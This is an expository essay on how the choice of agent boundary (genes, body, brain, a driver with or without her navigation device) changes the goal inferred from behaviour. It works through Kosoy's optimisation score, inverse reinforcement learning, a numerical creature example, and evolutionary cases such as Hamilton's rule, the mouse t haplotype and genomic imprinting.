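# How the Choice of Agent Boundary Determines Which Goal Is Inferred from Behaviour

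## How a goal is inferred from behaviour, and what the agent boundary does

Goal inference means working out what a system is trying to achieve from what it does. People do this informally all the time. For example, if a neighbour leaves the house every morning with a lead in her hand, she is probably going to walk a dog. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists do it mathematically. They take a record of behaviour, consider the goals that might explain it, and compute which goal the behaviour serves best, usually with a penalty for goals that are complicated to state.

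Before anyone can run such a computation, somebody has to specify what the agent is. There are several options even for the neighbour, because a human being is a body that contains a brain, the brain has parts, and nearly every cell carries genes. Each of these is a *candidate agent*, a system that somebody might take to be the one with the goal. If the genes are the agent, a person's life can look like a pursuit of genetic fitness, the expected contribution to later generations. If the agent is the brain or some part of it, the same life can look like a pursuit of reward (the signal inside the brain that reinforces behaviour) or of the person's values (what he or she cares about on reflection).

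### Policies, utility functions and boundaries

A woman drives to work with a navigation device on the dashboard. She follows its spoken directions and parks at about half past eight.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an output for every history of inputs. The driver's policy covers what she did this morning and also what she would have done if the device had sent her left at the bridge, or if a lorry had blocked the lane. A *utility function* formally states a goal by giving each outcome a number. "Arrive early" might become minus the number of minutes between her front door and the car park, and "obey the device" might become the share of spoken directions that the car's path matches. The *agent boundary* determines which signals are the agent's inputs, which are its outputs, and what counts as its environment. If we draw the boundary around the driver, her inputs include the device's voice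 and the view through the windscreen, her outputs include the movements of her hands and feet, and the device, the car and the traffic are part of her environment.

### The scoring rule

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents and on AI alignment, has proposed a rule for scoring how well a goal accounts for a policy. She presented it in a recorded talk on a protocol called Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, under which an AI would identify its user and then serve the user's goal. Tamsin Leake's *PreDCA* is a written summary of that talk, with a warning from Leake that it may misunderstand the original. It gives the rule as follows:

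g(G|U) = −log Pr[ U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*) ], for a random policy π drawn from ξ

Here G is the agent, a program together with its boundary. ⌈G⌉ is the boundary alone, G* is the policy the program actually carries out, and ξ is a probability distribution over the policies the agent might have had instead. U(⌈G⌉, π) is the utility the world would have if the space inside the boundary held a program with policy π. The calculation replaces the agent's policy with one drawn at random from ξ and checks whether the resulting utility is at least as high as the actual utility. If this happens in half the draws, g is 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms). If it happens in one draw out of 1,024, g is 10 bits. From here on, g is called the *optimisation score*.

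Leake's verbal explanation reverses the formula's inequality, describing the chance that a random policy does worse than the agent. On that reading, the most inept agents would score highest, so the formula is the version to follow.

The score g depends only on how the utility function ranks policies. Doubling every utility, or changing the scale in any other way that preserves this ranking, leaves g unchanged. A utility function that gives every outcome the same number makes every policy optimal, so it trivially fits all behaviour. But every random policy then ties with the actual one, and ties count as doing at least as well, so the probability is 1 and g is zero.

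### Why complicated goals pay a penalty

The goal "do exactly what was done" is a much more troublesome candidate. Its utility function gives 1 to the actual policy and 0 to any other. No random policy can match the agent on this goal except by being identical to it, so no other goal can have a higher optimisation score. A goal like this can be constructed for anything, so the optimisation score alone would count everything as a perfect optimiser. Leake's example is a table, which is extremely good at being the exact table it is. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a broken thermostat with the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees whatever happens, and a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

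Kosoy's answer is to charge each goal for its length. K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the utility function U, and the probability that G has the goal U is

Pr[U] ∝ 2^−K(U) / Pr[ U(⌈G⌉, π) ≥ U(⌈G⌉, G*) ]

Up to a constant, log Pr[U] equals g(G|U) − K(U), so the most likely goal is the one whose optimisation score exceeds its simplicity penalty by the most. Each extra bit of difference doubles the odds. Leake also uses this difference to rate how much of an agent a program is. The value for the best goal is the *agency score*, which we consider later as a possible way to choose the boundary.

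In an example used in discussions of Kosoy's proposal, Alice picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato, in that order, from a large and varied basket. The goals "pick an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" and "pick red things" both fit her behaviour perfectly, but the second is much shorter.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how the goal with the shorter description is inferred. Suppose the basket holds 32 kinds of produce, 8 of them red, and somebody refills it after each pick. Random policies choose each kind with equal probability. Naming one of 32 kinds takes 5 bits, and naming one of eight colours takes 3. Both goals also need a program of length c to check Alice's picks against the description.

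| Goal | Optimisation score | Simplicity penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact list, 4 picks | 20 bits | 20 + c | −c |
| Red things, 4 picks | 8 bits | 3 + c | 5 − c |
| The exact list, 20 picks | 100 bits | 100 + c | −c |
| Red things, 20 picks | 40 bits | 3 + c | 37 − c |

After four picks, "red things" leads the exact list by 5 bits, or odds of 32 to 1. The list makes no net gain, because each new pick adds 5 bits to its score and 5 bits to its description length. The red goal gains 2 bits per pick without its description getting longer. Four picks may still be too few to show that Alice has a goal at all, because if c is larger than 5, a very short utility function that is indifferent to everything could score higher overall. Twenty red picks would be enough for any reasonable c.

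That cancellation depends on which random policies the calculation uses. Suppose Alice picks by working through the digits of pi. A short program now generates all her picks, so the goal of copying them exactly takes few bits to state however long she goes on. Its optimisation score still rises by 5 bits with each pick, so it wins by a growing margin. Similarly, if listing a person's lifetime of actions takes far more bits than describing their brain, "act exactly as this brain would" can score higher than anything we would ordinarily call a goal.

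The fix is to make simple policies more likely in the random draw, so that each policy has a probability of at least roughly 2^−K, where K is the length of the shortest program for that policy. Alice's policy then turns up often enough that the goal of copying it can score no more than about K bits, and the penalty for that goal is also about K bits. The choice of ξ, the distribution used for the draw, therefore matters as much as the penalty, although it gets far less attention.

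Both quantities are idealisations. No algorithm can compute K(U) for every U, and changing the programming language can shift its value by up to a constant, which matters when two goals differ by only a few bits.

### What changes when the boundary moves

The agent boundary appears on both sides of the inequality and also determines what kind of policy ξ can contain. The commute example illustrates the consequences.

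If the agent boundary is redrawn to enclose both the driver and the device, the spoken directions become internal to the agent. The inputs are now satellite signals, traffic data and the view of the road, and the outputs are still the movements of the driver's hands and feet. If the boundary encloses only the device, the outputs are the spoken directions, and the driver is part of the environment. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) treats the clean separation of agent from environment as a strong assumption, and adds that the contour between them already defines which kinds of interaction are possible. A policy is a rule from inputs to outputs, so each boundary yields a different policy for the same commute.

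The agent boundary also changes which random policies the behaviour is compared with. If the driver is the agent, the random policies are other ways of responding to the voice and the road, such as ignoring the voice or turning left at every junction. The device still gives sensible directions in all of them. If the driver and device together are the agent, the random policies are all the ways of turning satellite signals into steering, and hardly any of them cross the city. If the device is the agent, they are other directions it might give, most of which would not take a driver who followed them anywhere near her office.

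The calculation replaces the agent's policy with random ones while holding everything outside the agent boundary fixed, so the boundary determines which results are attributed to the agent. Suppose the car has a system that keeps it in its lane whatever the driver does. If that system is treated as part of the environment, nearly every random policy keeps the car in its lane, so the driver's optimisation score for lane-keeping is close to zero. If the system is included in the agent, the score is much higher, even though the car behaves the same way.

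Together these changes can lead to a different inferred goal. Suppose that about once a week the device uses stale traffic data and sends the woman into a queue she can plainly see from the junction, and she joins it anyway. With the driver as the agent, any policy that obeys the device gets her to work as early as her own policy does, and some disobedient policies get her there sooner. So fewer policies do at least as well as hers at obeying than at arriving early. Since both goals are short to state, the inferred goal is "obey the device".

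Now take driver and device together. The directions are no longer among the inputs, and a random policy for the combined system need not produce any directions to obey. To keep "obey the device" in the running, the utility function would have to contain a program that works out what the device would have said, and K(U) would rise by something like the length of the routing software. "Arrive early" costs what it did before and still has a high optimisation score, because so few ways of steering reach the office by half past eight. It wins easily. The woman, the device, the queue and the car have not changed in any respect. (The next section runs a calculation of this kind in full, for one creature and four boundaries.)

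The same effect occurs in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from a numerical reward. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, examined the function Q*, which gives the best long-run reward obtainable after each action in each situation. Q* generally depends on where the boundary is drawn, even though for many existing algorithms the boundary is a "subjective choice" that does not affect what the algorithm does. Some standard mathematical assumptions about a learning problem can also hold under one boundary and fail under another. Jiang was concerned with the soundness of proofs about learning algorithms, where the reward is already known, so the result does not bear directly on people's goals. It does show that quantities people treat as facts about an agent can depend on a boundary that does not affect the agent's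 behaviour.

Abel and colleagues claim that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. They cite Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, where the stick may count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on the activity. They also describe a learning program built on a neural network, whose boundary could include every layer of the network and the random-number generator, or only the last few layers.

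### Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the boundary in place

Inverse reinforcement learning, the best-known technical form of goal inference, mostly passes over the choice of agent boundary. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program is given a reward and finds behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning "flips the problem", as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* puts it, and tries to recover the reward function from observed behaviour. Stuart Russell posed the question in 1998. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and derived three algorithms for finding one. The two intended uses were teaching machines skills by demonstration and ascertaining the reward function that a natural system optimises. The second use should raise the question of the boundary,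 because human beings are natural systems.

The question of where to draw the agent boundary does not come up in inverse reinforcement learning, because the data already assume an answer. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the standard problem, in which the researcher has the transition probabilities and a set of recorded trajectories, lacks only the reward, and looks for one that makes the demonstrator's policy optimal. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each trajectory is a sequence of state-action pairs. To record behaviour in this form, someone must already have decided which events were actions and which were features of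 the world, and that decision is the agent boundary.

Both papers acknowledge that the problem is ill-posed because many reward functions explain the same behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere. Researchers have responded by adding principles for choosing among rewards, such as a preference for simple ones. These principles compare rewards for a fixed policy. Moving the agent boundary changes the policy, so a better way of ranking rewards does not address the effect of moving it.

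Goal inference usually assumes that the environment is known and only the goal is missing. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) instead combines the two in a single object that describes both what the agent believes and what it is trying to do. The task is to find which of these objects would make a given policy optimal. Because that policy already has inputs and outputs, the agent boundary is fixed before the inference begins.

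*IRL in General Environments*, a short proposal, observes that researchers often don't specify how to turn raw observations into a record of human actions, or what the space of available actions would be. In the online discussion below it, its author says they could not recall anyone who had presented an idea for inverse reinforcement learning and flagged this as a threat to the whole enterprise. A researcher familiar with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley objected to the tone, replying that people there do not regard the method as nearly complete. Nobody in the discussion offered a procedure for identifying the actions.

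Many applications don't require an explicit choice of agent boundary. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites reports of success in predicting trajectories for self-driving vehicles. Engineers designed a car's steering wheel and pedals as its controls, so a log of their positions is a log of actions. The human body has no parts designated in this way. A nerve impulse travelling from the brain to the hand is an output if the agent is the brain, but an internal event if the agent is the whole body.

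## A worked calculation: one creature, four boundaries

An imaginary creature makes 26 choices, each between two options. In every choice, one option is better for the creature's fitness, one brings more reward and one suits its values better, but often no single option does all three. The numbers are hand-picked, so the example illustrates the method and is not evidence of how real animals behave.

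| Kind of choice | Number | Agree with fitness | Agree with reward | Agree with values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily reactions | 12 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Food choices | 8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Deliberate choices | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| All | 26 | 19 | 11 | 16 |

The bodily reactions are fever, vomiting and inflammation. They feel bad, so they never agree with reward, but they tend to keep the creature alive. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, lists vomiting and inflammation among the body's protective responses, which usually do little harm compared with the catastrophe they can prevent. *Let fever do its job* asks doctors to weigh the likely protective role of fever against the need to treat pain and discomfort, which is roughly the conflict between the fitness and reward columns. Nesse also expects many false alarms. Vomiting up a harmless meal still counts as agreeing with fitness, because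 a creature that reacts to every suspicious meal will on average leave more descendants than one that waits to be sure.

When choosing food, the creature always takes whatever tastes better, which is good for its fitness half the time. In its deliberate choices, it always acts on its values, even when this means less pleasure or fewer descendants.

The body makes all 26 choices. The brain makes the last 14 (food and deliberate choices), and the planning part of the brain makes only the last 6.

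### Scoring the body, the brain and the planning part

Each goal's utility function counts the choices that match the goal. A random policy makes each choice by flipping a fair coin. The optimisation score is −log₂ of the probability that a random policy matches the goal at least as often as the creature does.

With the body as the agent, there are 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 equally likely sequences of coin flips. Of these, 971,712 (about 1.4%) agree with fitness at least 19 times, which gives 6.11 bits. For values, 16.3% of sequences agree at least 16 times, which gives 2.61 bits. The creature agrees with reward only 11 times, fewer than the 13 expected by chance, so 83.7% of sequences do at least as well, which gives 0.26 bits.

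If we redraw the boundary around the brain, the bodily reactions become part of the environment. They still add 12 to the fitness count, but they add the same 12 whichever policy the brain has, so they cancel out of the comparison. That leaves 14 choices, with 16,384 possible sequences. Of these, 470 agree with reward at least 11 times (5.12 bits), and 1,471 agree with values at least 10 times (3.48 bits). Fitness agrees with 7 of the 14 choices, the average for coin flips, and its score drops to 0.73 bits.

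With the planning part as the agent, there are 64 sequences. One of them agrees with values all six times, so values score 6 bits. Fitness and reward each have 3 agreements, and 42 of the 64 sequences have at least that many, so each scores 0.61 bits.

The division between brain and body is less tidy in real animals than in this example. Ilanges, Shiao and colleagues (2022), in *Brainstem ADCYAP1+ neurons control multiple aspects of sickness behaviour*, found that a group of brainstem neurons can control an animal's responses to a bacterial toxin. *Rotavirus Sickness Symptoms* treats fever and vomiting as defensive responses from the brain, and *A body–brain circuit that regulates body inflammatory responses* describes neurons that signal developing inflammation to the brain. If the brain controls all 12 reactions, it makes all 26 choices, so its scores are the same as the body's and fitness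 scores highest. The "brain" in this example therefore has to mean something like the parts that select food and make plans.

### Scoring the genes

The genes don't pick individual meals. In the example, their output is the wiring that determines which of four tastes the brain will reward. Each taste can be rewarding or not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible wirings. The creature meets each taste once and eats only what its brain rewards, with these effects on its number of offspring:

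- sweet: +2
- savoury: +1
- sour: −1
- bitter: −2

The actual wiring rewards sweet and savoury. This resembles the usual pattern in mammals. *Experience-dependent changes in affective valence of taste in male mice* describes sweet and savoury (umami) tastes as innately attractive and sour and bitter ones as innately aversive, although experience can alter these preferences. Other wirings are physically possible. In *Neuroscience of taste*, Hellekant (2024) describes how researchers engineered mice with the nerve fibres for sweetness connected to bitter receptors and those for bitterness connected to sweet receptors. The mice preferred bitter solutions to sweet ones.

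The actual wiring yields 3 offspring, more than any of the other 15. Because only 1 of the 16 wirings does this well, its fitness score is 4 bits.

We measure reward by counting the tastes the brain rewards, and the actual wiring rewards two. Of the 16 possible wirings, six reward exactly two tastes, four reward three and one rewards all four, so 11 deliver at least as much reward as the actual wiring, and the score is 0.54 bits. A creature wired like the engineered mice, except with the original's liking for savoury food, would get just as much reward as the original but lose one offspring overall. Total reward is therefore a poor explanation of why the genes produce this particular wiring.

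*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) sets out the general version of this problem, in which a measure of fitness determines which reward function is best for an animal. Natural selection may not find the best one. In the simulations of *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), the evolved rewards for poor and poisonous foods were less stable than those for normal food. If the creature's brain also rewarded sour food by mistake, it would have 2 offspring, and 3 of the 16 wirings produce at least that many. Fitness would then score 2.42 bits and reward 1.68, so fitness would still lead, but by much less than before.

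### The results

| Agent | Fitness (bits) | Reward (bits) | Values (bits) | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | 4.00 | 0.54 | not defined | fitness |
| Body | 6.11 | 0.26 | 2.61 | fitness |
| Brain | 0.73 | 5.12 | 3.48 | reward |
| Planning part | 0.61 | 0.61 | 6.00 | values |

(Nothing in the example says which tastes suit the creature's values, so the genes have no score for values.)

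Each of the three goals ranks first in at least one row of the table, even though the creature's behaviour is the same throughout. Here we compare values only within a row. We discuss later whether the body's 6.11 bits can be compared with the planning part's 6.00.

The same goals score highest under a different measure. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness as how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming that it acts at random. For this creature, the best prediction for each goal is that behaviour agrees with the goal at a constant rate, equal to the rate in the record. Converted to bits, the scores for fitness, reward and values, in that order, are 4.15, 0.45 and 1.01 for the body, 0, 3.51 and 1.92 for the brain,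 and 0, 0 and 6 for the planning part.

Reward does slightly better for the body on this measure than on the optimisation score because the measure treats reliably missing a goal as just as goal-directed as reliably achieving it, and the body agrees with reward a little less often than chance. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this property and suggest a change of sign for anyone who wants to remove it.

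### Adding the simplicity penalty

The calculation so far ignores how complicated each goal is. If all the goals in a row had descriptions of the same length, the scores would convert directly into odds. For the body, fitness would be about 11 times as likely as values; for the brain, reward would be about 3 times as likely as values; and for the planning part, values would be 42 times as likely as either rival.

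The descriptions are unlikely to be equally short. In the planning part, values lead by 6.00 − 0.61 = 5.39 bits, so they remain the inferred goal only if their description is less than about 5.39 bits longer than those of the rival goals. One letter of ordinary computer text takes 8 bits, and a description of what somebody cares about would surely need more than one extra letter. The margin is smaller in the brain, where values replace reward as the inferred goal if reward's description is more than 1.65 bits longer. In the body, fitness keeps its lead over values if its description is up to 3.50 bits longer.

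These margins are small because the record is short. The optimisation score for a series of coin-flip choices cannot exceed one bit per choice, so it is at most 26 bits for the body, 14 for the brain and 6 for the planning part. MacDermott and colleagues prove a similar limit for their measure, and note that larger decision problems give more opportunity to find evidence of a goal. Six choices are too few to justify attributing a complicated goal to anything, even if all six serve it.

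### A longer record

An observer could try to fix this by watching the creature for longer. Suppose they record 12 deliberate choices instead of 6, in the same proportions as before, so that 6 agree with fitness, 6 with reward and all 12 with values. The data on bodily reactions and food choices stay the same.

| Agent | Choices | Fitness (bits) | Reward (bits) | Values (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
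| Body | 32 | 5.32 | 0.30 | 5.32 |
| Brain | 20 | 0.77 | 4.12 | 7.40 |
| Planning part | 12 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 12.00 |

The planning part's result is now much more robust, because values would still win with a simplicity penalty up to 11.29 bits larger than their rivals'. But the inferred goal of the brain has changed to values, which agree with 16 of its 20 choices and score 7.40 bits, while reward agrees with 14 and scores 4.12. In the body, fitness and values tie at 22 agreements out of 32, so the result depends on the simplicity penalty. Another 6 deliberate choices of the same kind would put values ahead in the body too, by 28 agreements to 25.

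The answer changed because the record now contains a higher proportion of choices in which the creature acts on its values. The creature is no more principled than before. Doubling all three kinds of choice would have doubled every count in the first table and left the order of the goals the same for every agent. An observer who watched the creature mainly at mealtimes would be more likely to conclude that its brain pursues reward, while watching mainly during illnesses would give more evidence that its body pursues fitness.

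So the boundary alone doesn't determine the goal, at least when a utility function counts choices one by one. We also need to know which situations belong in the record and how often each should appear. An observer sees only some of the situations that a policy covers.

### How much the numbers depend on the set-up

I have given every choice equal weight, which is particularly unrealistic for fitness. Whether to have children matters far more to fitness than whether to vomit on one occasion.

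Suppose one of the deliberate choices that went against fitness affected fitness more than the other 25 choices combined. Half of all random policies make that choice differently, and every one of them would then have higher fitness than the creature. The body's fitness score would fall from 6.11 bits to 0.99, below the 2.61 bits for values.

The result for the brain also depends on the hand-picked counts. If one more food choice had agreed with the creature's values, reward and values would have tied at 11 agreements each. The planning part's result depends less on the counts, because values agree with all of its choices and the other goals agree with only half.

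The scores also depend on how the random policies are drawn. As explained earlier, there are good reasons to make simple policies more likely, and "always take the more pleasant option" is very simple. Suppose this policy comes up one time in eight and the other draws are coin flips, as before. The pleasant policy agrees with reward in all 14 of the brain's choices, so a random policy is now much more likely to do as well as the creature on reward, and reward's score falls from 5.12 bits to 2.74. The same policy agrees with values only 7 times, fewer than the creature's 10, so the score for values rises slightly, from 3.48 bits to 3.67. Values now score higher than reward in the brain, even though the boundary and the 14 choices haven't changed.

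## Genes or the whole organism as the agent: the case for fitness

In the worked example, fitness scored highest for both the genes and the body, but only because of the hand-picked numbers. Biologists have better reasons for linking fitness to these two boundaries, having spent decades working out when it makes sense to treat a gene or an organism as an agent. The two choices usually lead to the same predictions, but in a few well-studied cases what is good for a gene is bad for the animal that carries it.

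### Hamilton's rule

Some animals help their relatives at the expense of their own offspring, which is puzzling if selection favours whoever leaves the most young. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that selection can favour such help when

rb > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures genetic similarity compared with the rest of the population, so it is 1 for identical twins and 0 for a random member. In most animals it is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings.

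Suppose a bird gives up one chick to help her full sister raise three more. Her relatedness to her sister (r) times the number of extra chicks (b) is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. This is more than the one chick she gives up, so selection favours helping. For a half-sister, r is 1/4, so rb is only 0.75 and selection favours raising her own chick.

Counting copies of one rare gene carried by the helper shows where the rule comes from. Each of her own chicks has a 1/2 chance of carrying the gene, so giving up one chick loses half a copy on average. Her full sister also has a 1/2 chance of carrying it, so each of the sister's chicks has a 1/4 chance, and three extra chicks add 0.75 copies on average. Helping therefore produces a net gain of a quarter of a copy, even though the helper has one fewer chick of her own.

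Hamilton also defined a quantity for the individual, called *inclusive fitness*. *Extending the range of additivity in using inclusive fitness* explains that this is the individual's number of offspring, minus whatever is due to its social environment, plus its effects on other individuals' offspring, weighted by relatedness.

### The gene as the agent

Richard Dawkins argued in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that adaptations ultimately serve genes. Sterelny (2001) explains the reasoning in *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*. Selection takes many generations to build anything complicated, so whatever it acts on has to last. Organisms don't last, and they don't copy themselves, because sexual reproduction mixes two genomes and an injury to a parent does not pass to its young. Genes form long chains of near-perfect copies, and some chains spread at the expense of others because of what the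 genes do.

Genes can affect more than the body that carries them. Sterelny describes a parasitic barnacle that chemically castrates and feminises the crab it lives on. The barnacle's genes spread because of their effect on the crab's body. If we draw the agent boundary around those genes, the crab is part of the environment they act on, and the barnacle's own body has no special status.

Gardner and Welch, in *A formal theory of the selfish gene*, expressed the idea of the gene as an agent as an optimisation problem. The agent is a physical piece of DNA at one position in one cell. Its strategy is the trait it produces, and its alternatives are the traits that other alleles (versions of the gene) would produce in its place. Its objective is to maximise the number of DNA positions in the next generation that receive their material from it. They proved six correspondences between this problem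 and the standard mathematics of gene frequencies. For example, if every gene behaves optimally, selection cannot cause any of the alternative alleles to spread from rarity.

That result assumes that genes do not affect each other's copying. When they do, the quantity in the proofs becomes the gene's inclusive fitness, and selection can produce altruistic genes. Gardner and Welch therefore think that "selfish gene" is the wrong name for the theory.

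### The organism as the agent

Most biologists who study behaviour treat the animal as the agent. Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, gave this practice a mathematical basis. He started from the Price equation, which describes how the average frequency p of some gene changes over a generation:

w̄ Δp = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δpⱼ)

The covariance on the right is the effect of selection. It is positive if individuals with more copies of the gene have more offspring (w). The last term covers changes between parent j and its successful sperm or eggs. It averages zero if each gene copy has an equal chance of being passed on.

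An individual's fitness, w, depends partly on what others do to it. Grafen rearranged the sum so that each effect counts towards the individual who caused it, multiplied by relatedness. The covariance is then between the gene and inclusive fitness, so selection makes genes associated with higher inclusive fitness more common. He also proved that if no feasible mutation can spread, every individual's behaviour maximises its inclusive fitness.

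The proofs need strong assumptions. The effects of different helpers have to add up, and the payoff from an action cannot depend on how common that action is. The actor alone must determine what the action does, and all individuals must face the same range of situations on average.

Grafen gives an example of how counting offspring can give the wrong answer. A female social insect can either have two daughters of her own or help her sister have four instead of two. With a relatedness of 0.75, helping gains 1.5 daughters and costs 2, so she should not help. But if the daughters must found a nest together, and four succeed 60% of the time while two succeed only 10% of the time, helping gains 0.75 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.375 nests and costs 0.1, so she should help. The answer changes because the third and fourth daughters increase the chance of founding a nest more than the first two do.

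### Does selection maximise inclusive fitness?

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha concluded that no theory justifies the general claim that selection maximises fitness. According to Wilson's review, which has the same title, Okasha thinks that treating traits as adaptations has to be justified by evidence about particular traits.

Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, replied that this misses the point of the theorems. A trait can have an optimum even if real animals are far from it, and to define that optimum, biologists need to know who the agent is and what its goal is. Gardner argues that, under selection theory, the agent is the individual organism and its goal is inclusive fitness. Levin and Grafen (2019), in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, take a similar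 position. They accept that other quantities, such as offspring number, predict changes in gene frequency accurately in a wider range of models, but argue that social biology could hardly do without inclusive fitness to organise its questions.

Gardner's argument is not enough to infer a goal from behaviour. An animal far from its optimum could have a low optimisation score for fitness even if Gardner is right about its goal. The theorems are a good reason to include inclusive fitness among the candidate utility functions, but they don't show that it will score highest.

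### One body, one purpose

Treating the gene or the organism as the agent leads to the same inferred goal when the gene benefits by helping the whole organism survive. Sterelny's example is a gene that improves the camouflage of a bittern, a marsh bird. The bird's survival benefits that gene and every other gene in the bird.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, makes this alignment a condition for treating an organism as an agent at all. The condition, which he calls unity of purpose, is that the organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, the organism's fitness. This requires the genes behind those traits to have the same evolutionary interests. One of his counterexamples is an ant infected with a liver fluke. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is likely to eat it, which is what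 the fluke needs to complete its life cycle. The rest of the ant's behaviour helps it to survive, so a biologist who treats the infected ant as one agent will not understand what it is doing.

Wilson objects that unity comes in degrees. People have conflicting desires, and we still treat them as agents. Okasha discusses plants whose mitochondrial genes make them male-sterile, and Wilson asks why we couldn't say that such a plant tolerates the sterility, just as a person might put up with a bad habit. If a little disunity is acceptable, we can't use the unity condition to decide when to treat the genes, rather than the organism, as the agent.

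Even perfect unity among an organism's parts doesn't determine where to draw the agent boundary. In Gardner's example, a white blood cell engulfs a bacterium. We can treat the cell as an agent maximising its own inclusive fitness, or treat the whole body as the agent and the cell's action as part of the body's response to infection. Because the body's cells are clones with the same optimum, both descriptions yield the same predictions, and Gardner regards them as equally valid.

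### A gene that works against its carrier

A *segregation distorter* is a piece of DNA that gets into more than its fair share of sperm or eggs. The best-known one is the t haplotype, a block of linked genes on chromosome 17 of the house mouse. According to *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, a male with one copy makes equal numbers of sperm with and without it, but the t haplotype produces a poison that impairs the tails of the sperm and an antidote that protects only the sperm carrying the haplotype. In laboratory crosses reported in *Mate choice for genetic compatibility in the house mouse*, 89.7% of 175 offspring inherited the t haplotype when the father was the carrier. When the mother was the carrier, 51.8% of 203 offspring inherited it, which is consistent with an even chance.

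This harms the carriers. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* explains that mice with two copies die or are sterile, depending on the variant, which is why at most about 30% of the mice in a population carry it.

The table compares two cases for 100 embryos whose parents each have one copy of a lethal variant. The mother passes it on half the time in both cases, while the father passes it on half the time in one and 90% of the time in the other.

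| Per 100 embryos | Father transmits t 50% of the time | Father transmits t 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving offspring | 75 | 55 |
| Survivors with the father's t | 25 | 45 |
| Survivors with the mother's t | 25 | 5 |
| Surviving copies of t in total | 50 | 50 |

If the father is the agent and fitness is the goal, the higher rate is worse because he loses 20 offspring. He would do best never to pass on the t haplotype, since all 100 offspring would then survive. The higher rate is better if the agent is the t haplotype in his cells, because it gains 20 copies, and a rate of 100% would be better still. In this cross, the two agent boundaries therefore rank the possible rates in opposite orders.

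The gene-level agent could also be defined as the allele, meaning every copy of t in every mouse. The father's gain of 20 copies is then cancelled by the mother's loss of 20, and the total stays at 50. The allele still gains on its rival, because t makes up 50 of 110 surviving gene copies instead of 50 of 150. So whether disabling sperm helps the allele in this cross depends on whether its utility function is the number of copies or their share.

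The 90% rate may be too high for matings between two carriers. In the mate-choice experiment, 78.6% of 109 pups from such matings carried the t haplotype, although the rates in the other crosses implied 90.7%. A weaker distortion would shrink the differences in the table without changing their direction.

The t haplotype may also influence the whole mouse's behaviour. Males that carry distorters often do badly when a female mates with several males, which happens more in dense populations. Runge and Lindholm (2021), in *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system*, found that carriers of the t haplotype were more likely to leave home than other mice. They did not find that this tendency depended on local density, although one might expect it to if leaving were a way to avoid the competition. Still, an observer who saw a mouse leaving home would assume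 that the mouse was the agent, even though the behaviour might have evolved because it helps one part of chromosome 17.

### Maternal and paternal genes in the same body

In *genomic imprinting*, a gene's activity depends on which parent it came from. The biologist David Haig explains this by extending Hamilton's reasoning to the two halves of a genome. A foetus takes nourishment that its mother could otherwise use for her other young. Those young may have different fathers, so they are less likely to share the foetus's paternal genes than its maternal ones.

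Grafen gives the relatedness of half-siblings with the same mother as 1/2 for a maternal gene, 0 for a paternal gene, and 1/4 for a gene whose activity does not depend on its origin. Suppose a foetus can take extra food that will eventually give it one more offspring but leave its half-siblings with three fewer in total. A maternal gene does better if the foetus leaves the food, since the loss of 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 is more than the gain of 1. A paternal gene does better if the foetus takes the food, since it loses nothing through the half-siblings. Taking the food is also better for the organism as a whole, because the loss at the average relatedness is 1/4 × 3 = 0.75. If the half-siblings would lose five offspring, that loss rises to 1.25, and leaving the food becomes better for the organism, as it is for the maternal gene.

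*Retrotransposon gag-like 1 (RTL1) and the molecular evolution of self-targeting imprinted microRNAs* gives the classic example of this kind of opposition in real genes, two mouse genes with opposite effects on the embryo's growth. Igf2, which is active when inherited from the father, increases growth, and Igf2r counteracts it. In Haig's models, the winning strategy at such a locus is for one parent's copy to be completely silent while the other produces its preferred amount.

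*Do social insects support Haig's kin theory* describes Haig's theory as the most widely accepted explanation of imprinting. *Regulatory links between imprinted genes* presents it alongside a competitor, the co-adaptation theory, in which imprinting selects whichever parent's copy of a gene works better with other genes. If the co-adaptation theory is correct for a particular gene, the silencing of one copy is not evidence of a conflict.

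Gardner argues that the agents on the two sides of Haig's conflict must be physical pieces of DNA in one body, not alleles of the kind Dawkins had in mind. The same allele can come from the mother in one animal and from the father in another, so only a physical piece of DNA has a single parental origin.

### Carrying out adaptations without pursuing fitness

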